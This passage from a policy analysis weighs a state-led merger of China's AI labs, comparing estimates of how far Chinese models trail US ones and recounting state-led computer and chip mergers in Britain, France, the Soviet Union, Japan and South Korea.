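| Beijing | 40% for Chinese computing power, 30% for foreign |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |
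| Shanghai | 80% of training fees |

Hangzhou has set aside 10 billion yuan for vouchers over four years. It also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and up to 5 million yuan for products that factories can use. These sums are small beside DeepSeek's latest funding round, so they won't sustain a frontier lab. They matter more to young companies that might otherwise never train a model.

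The same rivalry spreads a limited supply of AI chips across many small data centres. Schaefer says local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether the grid could support them or anyone needed them. State companies and government agencies added to the problem by running their own machines instead of renting from a cloud. Chips scattered this way are of little use to a lab that needs tens of thousands in one place.

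Chinese experts have complained for some time about local governments all backing the same industries. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects several of their warnings. Pan Helin, an economist who advises MIIT, says that blind local support for new industries could create serious overcapacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sees no need for every province and city to do the same work, and fears that this duplication will leave "a tangle of bad debts". Guangxi's Party secretary, by contrast, said that the region could not be absent from AI, even though it plays little part in the national industry.

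Most of these critics want fewer local projects, which doesn't mean they want fewer frontier labs. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, came closer to arguing for fewer labs in 2023, when he called repeated development of foundation models "a tremendous waste of social resources". But Baidu already had such a model, so it stood to gain if others stopped building them.

Beijing has taken up the milder complaint. In August 2025, shortly after Xi questioned whether every province should pursue AI, a People's Daily commentary told local governments to follow different paths. The Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which gives planners more say over where data centres go. Fu expects enforcement to be uneven across provinces. If the policy works, China will have fewer small data centres and more chips in large ones, which might help its labs compete.

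### Centralised planning or managed pluralism

Johnson and Yu interpret this system differently. In Johnson's view, the Party is centralising technology planning under what it calls a "new national system". The state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Yu describes a "managed pluralism" in which the state provides energy, data centres and trained people, then invites companies to compete.

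Much of the evidence fits both readings. In both, the state builds infrastructure and companies build models, so the computing grid doesn't show which reading is right. The data group doesn't either, because Johnson could treat it as central planning and Yu could treat it as another piece of shared infrastructure.

Some of the evidence fits only Yu's reading. The state tells leading companies to choose their own technical routes in projects it pays for, it left Manus independent after blocking its sale, and it still lets cities bid against one another for AI companies. Planners who wanted to take over technical decisions would have had little reason to do any of this.

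Johnson's reading better explains orders aimed at particular people and purchases. Beijing could provide infrastructure for competing firms without approving family holidays or telling ByteDance which Nvidia chip to stop ordering. Yu could call these measures "managed", but if the term covers every kind of control, it doesn't rule anything out. The measures also count against Cheng and Lim's description of the state's dealings with AI companies as collaborative and non-coercive.

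Johnson's most direct evidence is an instruction to officials, at an MIIT meeting in June 2025, to "coordinate the layout" of general and industry-specific models. Doing this by assigning general models to particular companies would have been a large step towards consolidation. Eighteen months later, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu still build overlapping general models, and the five independents compete with all of them.

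Yu therefore describes how the labs work today more accurately than Johnson does, but Johnson may better describe where policy is going. The travel approvals, the Manus order and the reported chip order all date from September 2025 or later, whereas the city vouchers began earlier. The main evidence against a trend toward tighter state control is the Five-Year Plan's promise of autonomy, which is just as recent.

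## How far Chinese labs trail US labs, and why

In late 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best public US models by roughly two to eight months, depending on who measures and how. The size of the gap affects how urgent a merger would look to the Chinese government, and its causes determine whether a merger would help. Pooling chips could narrow the gap if Chinese labs trail because their chips are scattered among many companies, but it would help much less if they trail because they earn too little or because US labs guard their best methods.

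### From test scores to months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the days between a US model first reaching a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and a Chinese model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.

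The measured lag depends on the dates chosen. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had offered access to the model since 23 October, and counting to that day gives a lag of 52 days. On 3 December Kimi was still the leading open-weight model, and its level of performance had first been reached 93 days earlier. This second figure grows daily until a better model comes out, so the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just before the next one.

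A benchmark tells analysts little once the best models solve nearly all of it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dealt with this by dividing the past few years into eras and using the benchmarks that mattered in each. Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model of capability *C* will score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the values together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. On this index, Epoch AI finds, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three.

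The difference in ability between US and Chinese models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, a four-month lag would have meant a difference in loss of about 0.007 in 2025 and would mean about 0.05 now. Improvement on broader measures of ability has not sped up nearly as much, so a month of lag probably doesn't represent seven times the difference in ability that it did in 2025.

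### Tests, copying and unreleased models

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimated gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, puts the model 2.2 months behind the first US model with the same score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

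The use of public test problems may explain part of such differences. Problems on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private tests. This doesn't prove cheating, because a lab can also train a model in the skills that well-known tests measure without seeing the questions. Either way, estimates from public tests probably understate how far Chinese labs trail.

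Unpublished tests are less vulnerable to leaked answers but take longer to build. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models named in the title beat its hardest network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. When a Chinese model first beats the same network, the time between the US and Chinese results will give a lag that leaked answers can't easily distort.

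The effect of copying on the gap is harder to estimate. A lab can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and so match that model sooner than if it had to find the methods itself. The Chinese column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, published by DoNews, describes how accusations of distillation against Chinese labs grew in the autumn. US security agencies took up the issue, OpenAI published its first report on countering distillation, and Anthropic tightened its defences. Chinese labs then released little of note for two months, which critics took as proof that they had depended on copying.

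Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in late October, weakened that argument. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot started from its own K3 and trained it further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Moonshot could still have used answers it had collected before the defences went up. If copying matters, the measured gap understates how far Chinese labs are from finding new methods by themselves. A merger wouldn't change that, since five labs can copy a US model about as well as one.

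Unreleased models make the US lead larger than the public record suggests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives Anthropic's own scores on its internal version of Epoch's index. Fable 5.2, the leading public model in early December, scored 179.4, while internal models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3. Comparisons of Kimi with public models therefore miss at least two months of Anthropic's progress. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, and most of these comparisons would miss a stronger closed Chinese model because they count only open-weight models.

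### The estimates in late 2026

Official testers have looked most closely at hacking, where the gap is wider than on general tests. AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyberattack ability. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

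| Measure | Model | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka, December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, average for 2026) | Best open-weight model at the time | 4 months |
| Hacking tests (AISI, mid-2026) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
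| Government test suite (CAISI, April 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

In December, Chinese labs probably trailed US labs by about three to six months in general ability, and by longer in hacking. Models that US labs haven't released add an unknown amount to the gap.

The apparent gap can change within weeks. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, three behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later, in December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New US models had come out in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests behind the index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable. An official with little reason to propose a merger in October might have been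 alarmed by the December figures, even though Chinese labs had not become less capable.

### What Chinese developers say

Moonshot's own tests show Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but other Chinese developers have been more pessimistic. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap with the US may be widening. His remark is more credible because he made it the week Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, when he had reason to sound confident. A month earlier, DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 technical report that closed models were improving faster than open ones, and attributed V3.2's narrower world knowledge to less training compute.

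At the same conference, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the US leaders within three to five years. He explained that OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers.

Later measurements only partly support Tang. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if US labs now improve more each month than they did in 2025, the gap in ability can grow even as the time lag shrinks.

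### How much chips explain

The usual explanation for the gap is that Chinese labs can't train models as large as their US rivals can. Estimates of training compute partly support this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations, and the seven largest runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data. But Anthropic has the leading public model without a run in the top seven, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, also outside the top seven, scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index in October. About half of the notable models have no estimate, so the list may omit some large runs.

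Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since offered a reason why the rankings by compute and by ability differ. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to OpenAI's loss data and presents Anthropic's own. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 calculations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

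The gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 and 3.7 came from what Anthropic did after pretraining. All three models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

China could carry out a training run of 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second and manages perhaps 40 percent of that during training, so 47,000 of them could finish the run in about two months. Guizhou province alone has roughly that much capacity, although its chips are spread across several data centres and are also used for other work. GPT-6 Astra's run would take the same chips about 19 months. A Chinese lab would need a much larger pool of chips to follow OpenAI's route, but might not need one to follow Anthropic's.

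Anthropic's best models may have exceeded the limit. In a reply collected in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest ones could have used more.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A lab finds better algorithms by testing ideas, and most ideas fail. A chip shortage would therefore slow Chinese labs mainly by limiting how many ideas they can test, so the shortage would be harder to see in the size of their final training runs.

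Data may matter as much as either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 calculations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

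### Money and people

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan over the first seven months of the year, or about $0.7 billion a quarter, one-fourteenth as much. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's money went into infrastructure that will last for years, whereas a company that rents chips has to pay again each quarter.

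Most of that difference comes from revenue. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together earn about a fiftieth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models will depend more on economics than on ability, because investment follows revenue. DeepSeek spent about 23 yuan on infrastructure for every yuan it earned in those seven months.

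A shortage of skilled people explains less of the gap. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. A country short of capable researchers would struggle to staff so many teams. Each team may have few such researchers, though, and US labs can draw on labour that China can't recruit.

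US labs use their own models to speed up their research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Even on the lower estimate, a lab with better models gets more help in building the next ones. A Chinese lab three to six months behind has weaker models to help with its research, so part of the gap may sustain itself.

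A merger would directly address only one of these causes, the splitting of chips among many firms. Within China, having more chips hasn't been enough to put a company ahead. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have built most of the leading open-weight models, though Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are far richer. This suggests that the splitting of chips isn't the main cause, although the three richer companies may have better models that they keep closed, and they use many of their chips for other business.

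### What a merger could add

Outsiders can't count China's AI chips with any confidence, so spending is the best current guide to what pooling would do. If all five independent labs spent as much on compute as DeepSeek, a merger would give them a combined $3.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's spending advantage would fall from about fourteen to one to about three to one.

Chips that answer users' questions can't run experiments at the same time. Labs don't publish comparable figures for this everyday use, but Lin's remark suggests that it takes a larger share in China. If it took half of Anthropic's compute and 70 percent of the Chinese labs', Anthropic would have about five times as much compute for research as the merged lab:

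| | Compute spending per quarter | Left for research | Anthropic's advantage in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $0.7 billion | $0.2 billion | 24 to 1 |
| Five labs merged | $3.5 billion | $1.05 billion | 5 to 1 |
| Anthropic | $10 billion | $5 billion | |

Adding the big platforms to a merged project would make its pool of chips much larger. China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, while Google alone had about the same share and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. If half of China's chips stayed with everyday services, a merged project would have 7.5 percent, more than seven times DeepSeek's share. The gain would be smaller for a platform that already has more chips than DeepSeek. A company with 3 percent available for research, for example, would have only two and a half times as much after a merger. These shares are two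 years old, and China's may well have changed since chip spending took off in the US.

More chips don't speed up research in proportion. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In this formula, a lab with five times the compute and the same staff makes progress about twice as fast. A merged lab that also keeps the staff of all five labs makes progress five times as fast as one of them, but the discoveries of five separate labs also add up to five times those of one. The merged lab therefore gains only because its researchers share results and stop repeating each other's work. The more the labs already learn from each other's papers, the less they would gain by merging.

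The merger would also increase compute only once. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so a fivefold increase equals about 14 months of that growth. After that, the merged lab would be as far behind Anthropic in compute as DeepSeek was before the merger, unless its budget grew as fast as Anthropic's. With five labs already merged, Beijing could pool more chips only by taking them from the platforms' other services.

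### Competing from behind

Chinese labs can win customers without having the best model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Opus 5.5. But OpenAI charges the same as Moonshot for GPT-6.1 Sol, so price alone doesn't set the Chinese model apart.

Because Moonshot releases its model's weights, customers who download them can keep using the model even if Moonshot closes or Washington blocks its service, which a closed rival can't easily offer. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up at least 1.4 terabytes even after compression, so most users will need a data centre to run it. Open weights also help Moonshot cope with its shortage of chips, because foreign cloud companies can serve foreign users with Nvidia chips that Moonshot itself can't buy.

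Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance on real tasks, placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions from around the world. Interconnects expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive business work, where companies need a model that is good enough and very cheap.

When Moonshot gives away a model's weights and another company hosts it, Moonshot may earn nothing and doesn't see how people use it. According to Interconnects, closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. It also describes open models as stuck in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Chinese labs can prosper in that position, but they won't easily earn enough to fund a budget like Anthropic's.

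### Sharing designs without merging

Chinese labs can already build on each other's published designs, which is part of what a merger would allow. DeepSeek published the design of its V3 model in December 2024. V3 splits much of its network into 256 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It also saves memory by storing a compressed record of earlier text. Seven months later, Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 described a very similar design. Moonshot used 384 experts and, to reduce the computation needed for long texts, halved the number of attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones.

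Moonshot got a tested starting point without using its own chips to find one, and could concentrate on the parts it wanted to improve. Zhipu did something similar in February 2026. Its GLM-5 model used a method DeepSeek had published the previous autumn for skipping less relevant parts of a long text, though the three companies remained rivals throughout.

This kind of sharing gives labs less than a full merger would. Labs publish designs and weights much more readily than their training data, and if Patel and Han's result holds at larger scales, data accounts for more of the progress. A merged lab could combine private datasets, as well as records of failed experiments, which researchers tend not to publish.

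Merging the labs would make it harder for engineers to challenge a design. Moonshot's engineers could test and change DeepSeek's published design, and they had no obligation to use it. In a single lab, the managers who chose the design would also decide whether anyone got chips to test an alternative. Publication causes a milder version of the same problem, because rivals that all start from DeepSeek's design make fewer independent attempts and may share its flaws.

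Secrecy would do more damage than the merger itself. A merged lab that kept publishing could still use outside developers' improvements and let foreign companies host its models. If it stopped, it could still read other people's papers, but the remaining Chinese companies could no longer build on its work, and it would have to serve all its users with its own scarce chips. Beijing might accept those losses to keep a dangerous model under control. But secrecy would help China catch up only if hiding the labs' best ideas from US companies were worth more than sharing them among Chinese ones, which is unlikely while the US companies are ahead.

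## State-led mergers in computers and chips outside China

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, so customers could move to a bigger machine without rewriting their software. IBM budgeted about $500 million for research and development and $5 billion in all, according to *ICL Company Research and Development* (Campbell-Kelly, 1988). Over the next eight years, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan each reorganised their computer industries, largely to keep up with IBM.

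These mergers are the closest precedents for a merger of China's AI labs, because the companies were chasing a US leader that had far more money and kept releasing better products. South Korea's 1999 merger of two memory-chip makers is a further case, and the merged company eventually did very well.

### Britain: one company from two incompatible ranges

Britain's two main makers of business computers had each developed a range of computers to compete with IBM. International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) announced its 1900 series in 1964, and English Electric announced System 4 in 1965. Software written for one range didn't run on the other. By 1966 ICT was making a profit, while English Electric had made heavy losses because of the cost of developing System 4.

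The Labour government wanted a single computer company. It asked an accountant, John Pears, to study the idea, and in September 1966 he advised firmly against it, because the two companies' computer ranges were incompatible and development of both was too far along to stop. The new technology minister, Tony Benn, pursued the merger anyway. In July 1967 engineers from both companies spent three days in a London hotel discussing whether a future range could replace both. They thought the chances were good but couldn't yet estimate how much performance they would have to sacrifice. A year later, Benn told Parliament that the next computers would take over work from both ranges "without difficulty" (Hansard, 1968).

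International Computers Limited (ICL) opened in July 1968. It had 35,000 employees and was the largest computer company outside the US, according to the UK government's *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019). Benn had used money rather than legal force to bring about the merger. The state put in £17 million, made up of a £13.5 million research grant and £3.5 million for a 10.5 percent stake. Hansard (1976) confirms these sums. The state also favoured ICL when it bought computers. The Australian Computer Society's *ACS Heritage Project* says that ICL won 97.6 percent of the government's computer orders in its first year.

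The merger narrowed the gap with IBM in research spending. ICT had spent about £20 million ($56 million) over four years on the 1900 series, a ninth of what IBM spent on System/360 in a similar period. ICL planned to spend £90 million from 1968 to 1973, or about $43 million a year, roughly a third of IBM's earlier annual spending on System/360. Based on the spending figures given earlier, merging China's five independent labs would narrow the gap with Anthropic by a similar amount. But IBM had advanced in the meantime, and ICL had to use the same money to keep two old ranges competitive while it developed a new one.

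ICL chose the third range on paper. From January 1969, about sixty people in small teams compared seven options, and in May the board picked the most ambitious, a new architecture (the basic design that determines what programs a computer can run) (Campbell-Kelly, 1989). Campbell-Kelly considers the architecture masterly, and more advanced than anything ICL's competitors offered. Its weakness was that the planners had counted on demand for large central computers, but in the 1970s demand for small machines grew much faster. Building prototypes first, as Arrow recommended, wouldn't have corrected the forecast, though it might have shown how hard the software would be to write.

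ICL held talks about joint ventures with the French company CII and the American company CDC, and kept changing its specifications to suit them, which almost stopped development in 1970. A recession hit the computer industry, and a new Conservative government refused to rescue struggling companies. ICL laid off more than 3,000 people in the first half of 1971. The government relented and lent it £14.2 million in 1972 and another £25.8 million in 1973. ICL was to repay the money from profits above an agreed level, but its profits never reached that level, so it repaid nothing.

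The new range, the 2900 series, came out in October 1974, a year later than planned. Its main operating system was slow and full of bugs, and the one for mid-sized machines gave less than half the performance of IBM's equivalent. ICL didn't sell software that let the new machines run programs from both old ranges until April 1977, nearly nine years after Benn's assurance to Parliament. In the meantime it sold about 2,600 2903s, a much less ambitious small computer that its engineers had put together quickly from an existing processor project and the old 1900 instruction set.

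Ten years after the merger, ICL judged itself perhaps three years behind IBM in key parts of processor technology. In January 1979 IBM launched mid-sized machines that gave four times as much performance for the money as the ones they replaced. By early 1981 ICL expected to lose £50 million that year. Margaret Thatcher's government guaranteed £200 million of its bank loans for two years, on condition that ICL accept new managers.

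The new managers found that large computers brought in a third of ICL's revenue and used two-thirds of its research budget. They cut the 2900 range from five processors to two, dropped one of its two main operating systems and made a deal with the Japanese company Fujitsu for access to its chips. ICL recovered and repaid the loans, so the guarantee cost taxpayers nothing. The terms were much stricter than those of the 1972 and 1973 loans, because the state made its help conditional on new leadership.

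ICL eventually passed from British to Japanese ownership. The telecoms company STC took it over after a bid in 1984, and Fujitsu bought 80 percent in 1990. According to Archives of IT, Fujitsu was the sole owner by 1998 and dropped the ICL name in 2002.

The merger alone doesn't explain this decline. ICL outlasted General Electric and RCA, both rich American companies with a huge home market, which gave up making computers in 1970 and 1971. But the merger did leave ICL with the unusually expensive task of replacing two incompatible ranges at once. ICT on its own would have had only the 1900 series to replace, although that ageing design would have needed a successor by the mid-1970s anyway.

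A merged Chinese lab would have less trouble of this kind. Customers can usually move to another AI model with modest changes to their software, whereas a bank changing computers in 1968 might have had to rewrite all its programs.

### France: a champion without the largest firm

General Electric took control of France's best-known computer maker, Bull, in the mid-1960s. Charles de Gaulle's government therefore left Bull out of Plan Calcul, the national computer programme it launched in 1966. It backed a new company instead, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), formed mainly from two smaller French makers, CAE and SEA.

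*Plan Calcul* (2022), an archival history, finds that government officials first tried to avoid an "arsenal system", in which the state develops and buys technology for itself, as it does with weapons. The government still ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. A company in that position gets little warning from the market when its products are weak, because the body that pays for development also places many of the orders.

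CII was still too small to match IBM, so it set up Unidata with Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands to develop a common range of computers. The venture collapsed as the partners quarrelled, according to The Irish Times' *Seeing beyond Europe*.

France abandoned Plan Calcul in 1975, nearly nine years after the plan began. Time magazine reported that the government had approved a merger between CII, in which the state held 24 percent, and Honeywell Bull. Honeywell had taken over the old Bull from General Electric, another American company, when General Electric left the computer industry. France had therefore merged its champion with the company it had excluded at the start. The state nationalised the combined group in 1982, but by the mid-1990s Bull was in financial trouble and the government was preparing to privatise it, according to Tech Monitor's review of Paul Gannon's book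 on Europe's computer industry.

France's first merger is weak evidence against mergers in general, because the state combined two minor firms, which added little scale, and left the largest firm under foreign control. A Chinese project that combined a few start-ups without Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent could have the same problem.

### The Soviet Union: one design for everyone

The Soviet Union had no private computer companies to merge, but it had several incompatible computer designs. The BESM-6, its most advanced computer, used six bits per character, and the Minsk-32 used seven. In the second half of the 1960s, planners decided to replace these designs with the Unified System, a single family of computers copied from the IBM System/360.

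The date of the decision to copy the IBM design is uncertain, and planners probably reached it in stages. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, notes that the official history dates it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and its East European allies signed an agreement to cooperate, but that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked the plan about five years earlier. According to the CIA, the Soviets announced the project in 1967 and apparently made the final choice of the IBM design in 1969, though work on some models must have started before then.

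There were good arguments for adopting IBM's design. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum explains that IBM's eight-bit format had technical advantages and would let Soviet engineers write software fully compatible with the System/360. The Academy of Sciences also found that IBM programs needed far less memory than similar ones for the BESM machines. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists still wanted a home-grown design. Sergei Lebedev had designed the BESM computers, and his institute led the project at first. According to the museum, even his institute saw merits in IBM's system in its 1966 report.

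The engineers had an existing design to copy, but no help from IBM. Soviet organisations failed to get a licence for IBM's operating system in 1967, according to Kuzminskiy. Production of the copies began in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360 and two years after it announced a successor, System/370. Soviet bloc countries eventually built more than 15,000 of the machines, which spread a common standard, but they didn't catch up with IBM. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the decision to copy a great victory for the United States.

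The Soviet state standardised ordinary computing but still supported other approaches where it most needed performance. *System software history in the USSR and in the world* (Prokhorov, 2026) describes how original Soviet designs continued in parallel for science and defence.

Dijkstra's remark may put too much blame on copying. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers, and within a few years Fujitsu had better chips. Unlike the Soviet factories, the two companies had to compete for customers, and they could work with American engineers and eventually license IBM's software.

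### Japan: six makers in three pairs

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) first tried to make the country's computer companies share a single design. In 1966 NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu invested equally in Japan Software, a joint company that MITI hoped would write one operating system for all their computers. The companies couldn't agree on one, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Software (joint investment by NEC, Hitachi, and Fujitsu)*, and the ministry divided up the work instead. Japan Software was part of a five-year, 10-billion-yen effort to outperform IBM's System/360. MITI had no plans to buy the resulting machines, according to the museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project*, so the companies still had to think about what their own customers wanted.

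In April 1971, under American pressure, the Japanese government announced that it would open its protected computer market, a step it planned to complete by December 1975. MITI responded by offering grants for joint development. In October and November the six makers formed three pairs, which the museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* lists as Fujitsu and Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric and Oki.

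The companies in each pair didn't merge. Fujitsu and Hitachi, for example, both based their subsidised M Series on the architecture of IBM's System/370, but each announced its own models from November 1974, according to the museum's *M Series*, and sold them under its own brand. They jointly decided what software their computers should run, and kept competing over how well the computers ran it.

In 1975 the American company Amdahl began selling computers that could replace IBM's largest model and gave at least twice the performance for the money. It built them with Fujitsu's semiconductor technology, which Campbell-Kelly says was considerably ahead of IBM's. By 1981, ten years after the pairing, many in the industry considered Fujitsu's chip technology the best in the world, so ICL went to Fujitsu for help.

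MITI's pairing of companies doesn't fully explain their success. Fujitsu invested in Amdahl in 1971, the year the pairs formed, and gained an American partner whose founder had helped design System/360. Japan's companies were also protected at home for four more years after the policy changed.

### Sharing the research but not the products

MITI's next project was on chips rather than whole computers. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting far more components on one chip. Their association formally had seven members because it also included joint ventures between the five companies, according to METI, MITI's successor.

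The state paid 29 billion yen of the project's cost of about 70 billion, or 41 percent, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*. The US National Academies put the state's share at 60 percent and add that the companies had to repay it if the technology made a profit. The museum's figure is probably more reliable because the museum gives the underlying sums. By either figure, the companies spent a lot of their own money, so they had reason to object to research they didn't expect to use.

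The companies sent researchers to a joint laboratory to work alongside scientists from a government institute. According to the National Academies, the aim was to use electron beams to draw finer patterns on chips. All five companies needed this technique, whatever chips they planned to sell. But most of the project's research took place in the companies' own laboratories.

After 1980 the companies went back to working mostly on their own. A speaker quoted by the National Academies recalled almost no joint chip research in Japan during the 1980s. In that decade Japanese firms took the lead in memory chips of 64 kilobits and above. The Computer History Museum's *1978* credits the VLSI programme and a follow-on commercial phase with helping them overtake their rivals. The US complained about unfair state support, and American companies set up their own research consortia.

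It is hard to tell from one success how much the project contributed. Japan's telephone company, NTT, had already run a similar chip programme, and the five firms were strong electronics makers that would have worked on denser chips anyway. Firm-level studies of many Japanese consortia provide better evidence about the effect of joint research.

MITI's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was riskier. It was meant to produce computers that could reason by running logic programs on many processors at once. The ministry set up a central institute, borrowed researchers from the computer companies and paid nearly all the cost, more than 50 billion yen over about ten years. The institute built working machines, but they had almost no commercial use. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that specialised ones lost their advantage, and most AI researchers moved on to other methods.

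Engineers in the VLSI project knew that finer patterns would make better chips. The Fifth Generation institute committed early to logic programming, though nobody knew whether it would lead to useful AI. This difference fits the prediction that central funding does better when the target is clear. The Fifth Generation project's failure did little harm to Japan's computer industry because the companies had kept developing their own products. If MITI had merged them into the institute, Japan would have had much less to fall back on.

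### South Korea: the merger behind SK Hynix

South Korea had three large makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, when the Asian financial crisis struck in 1997. Samsung was the strongest, followed by Hyundai Electronics and LG Semicon. President Kim Dae-jung wanted the country's indebted conglomerates to swap businesses, in what Koreans called "Big Deals", so that each would concentrate on fewer industries. Under one of these deals, Hyundai would take over LG's chip business.

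LG gave in only under heavy pressure. State-controlled banks refused it new credit and threatened to call in existing loans, according to Newlands, and its chairman agreed to sell after meeting the president in January 1999. The two companies then fought over the terms. Tech Monitor described a "three-sided war" between them and the government, and warned that the delay was damaging the chip industry.

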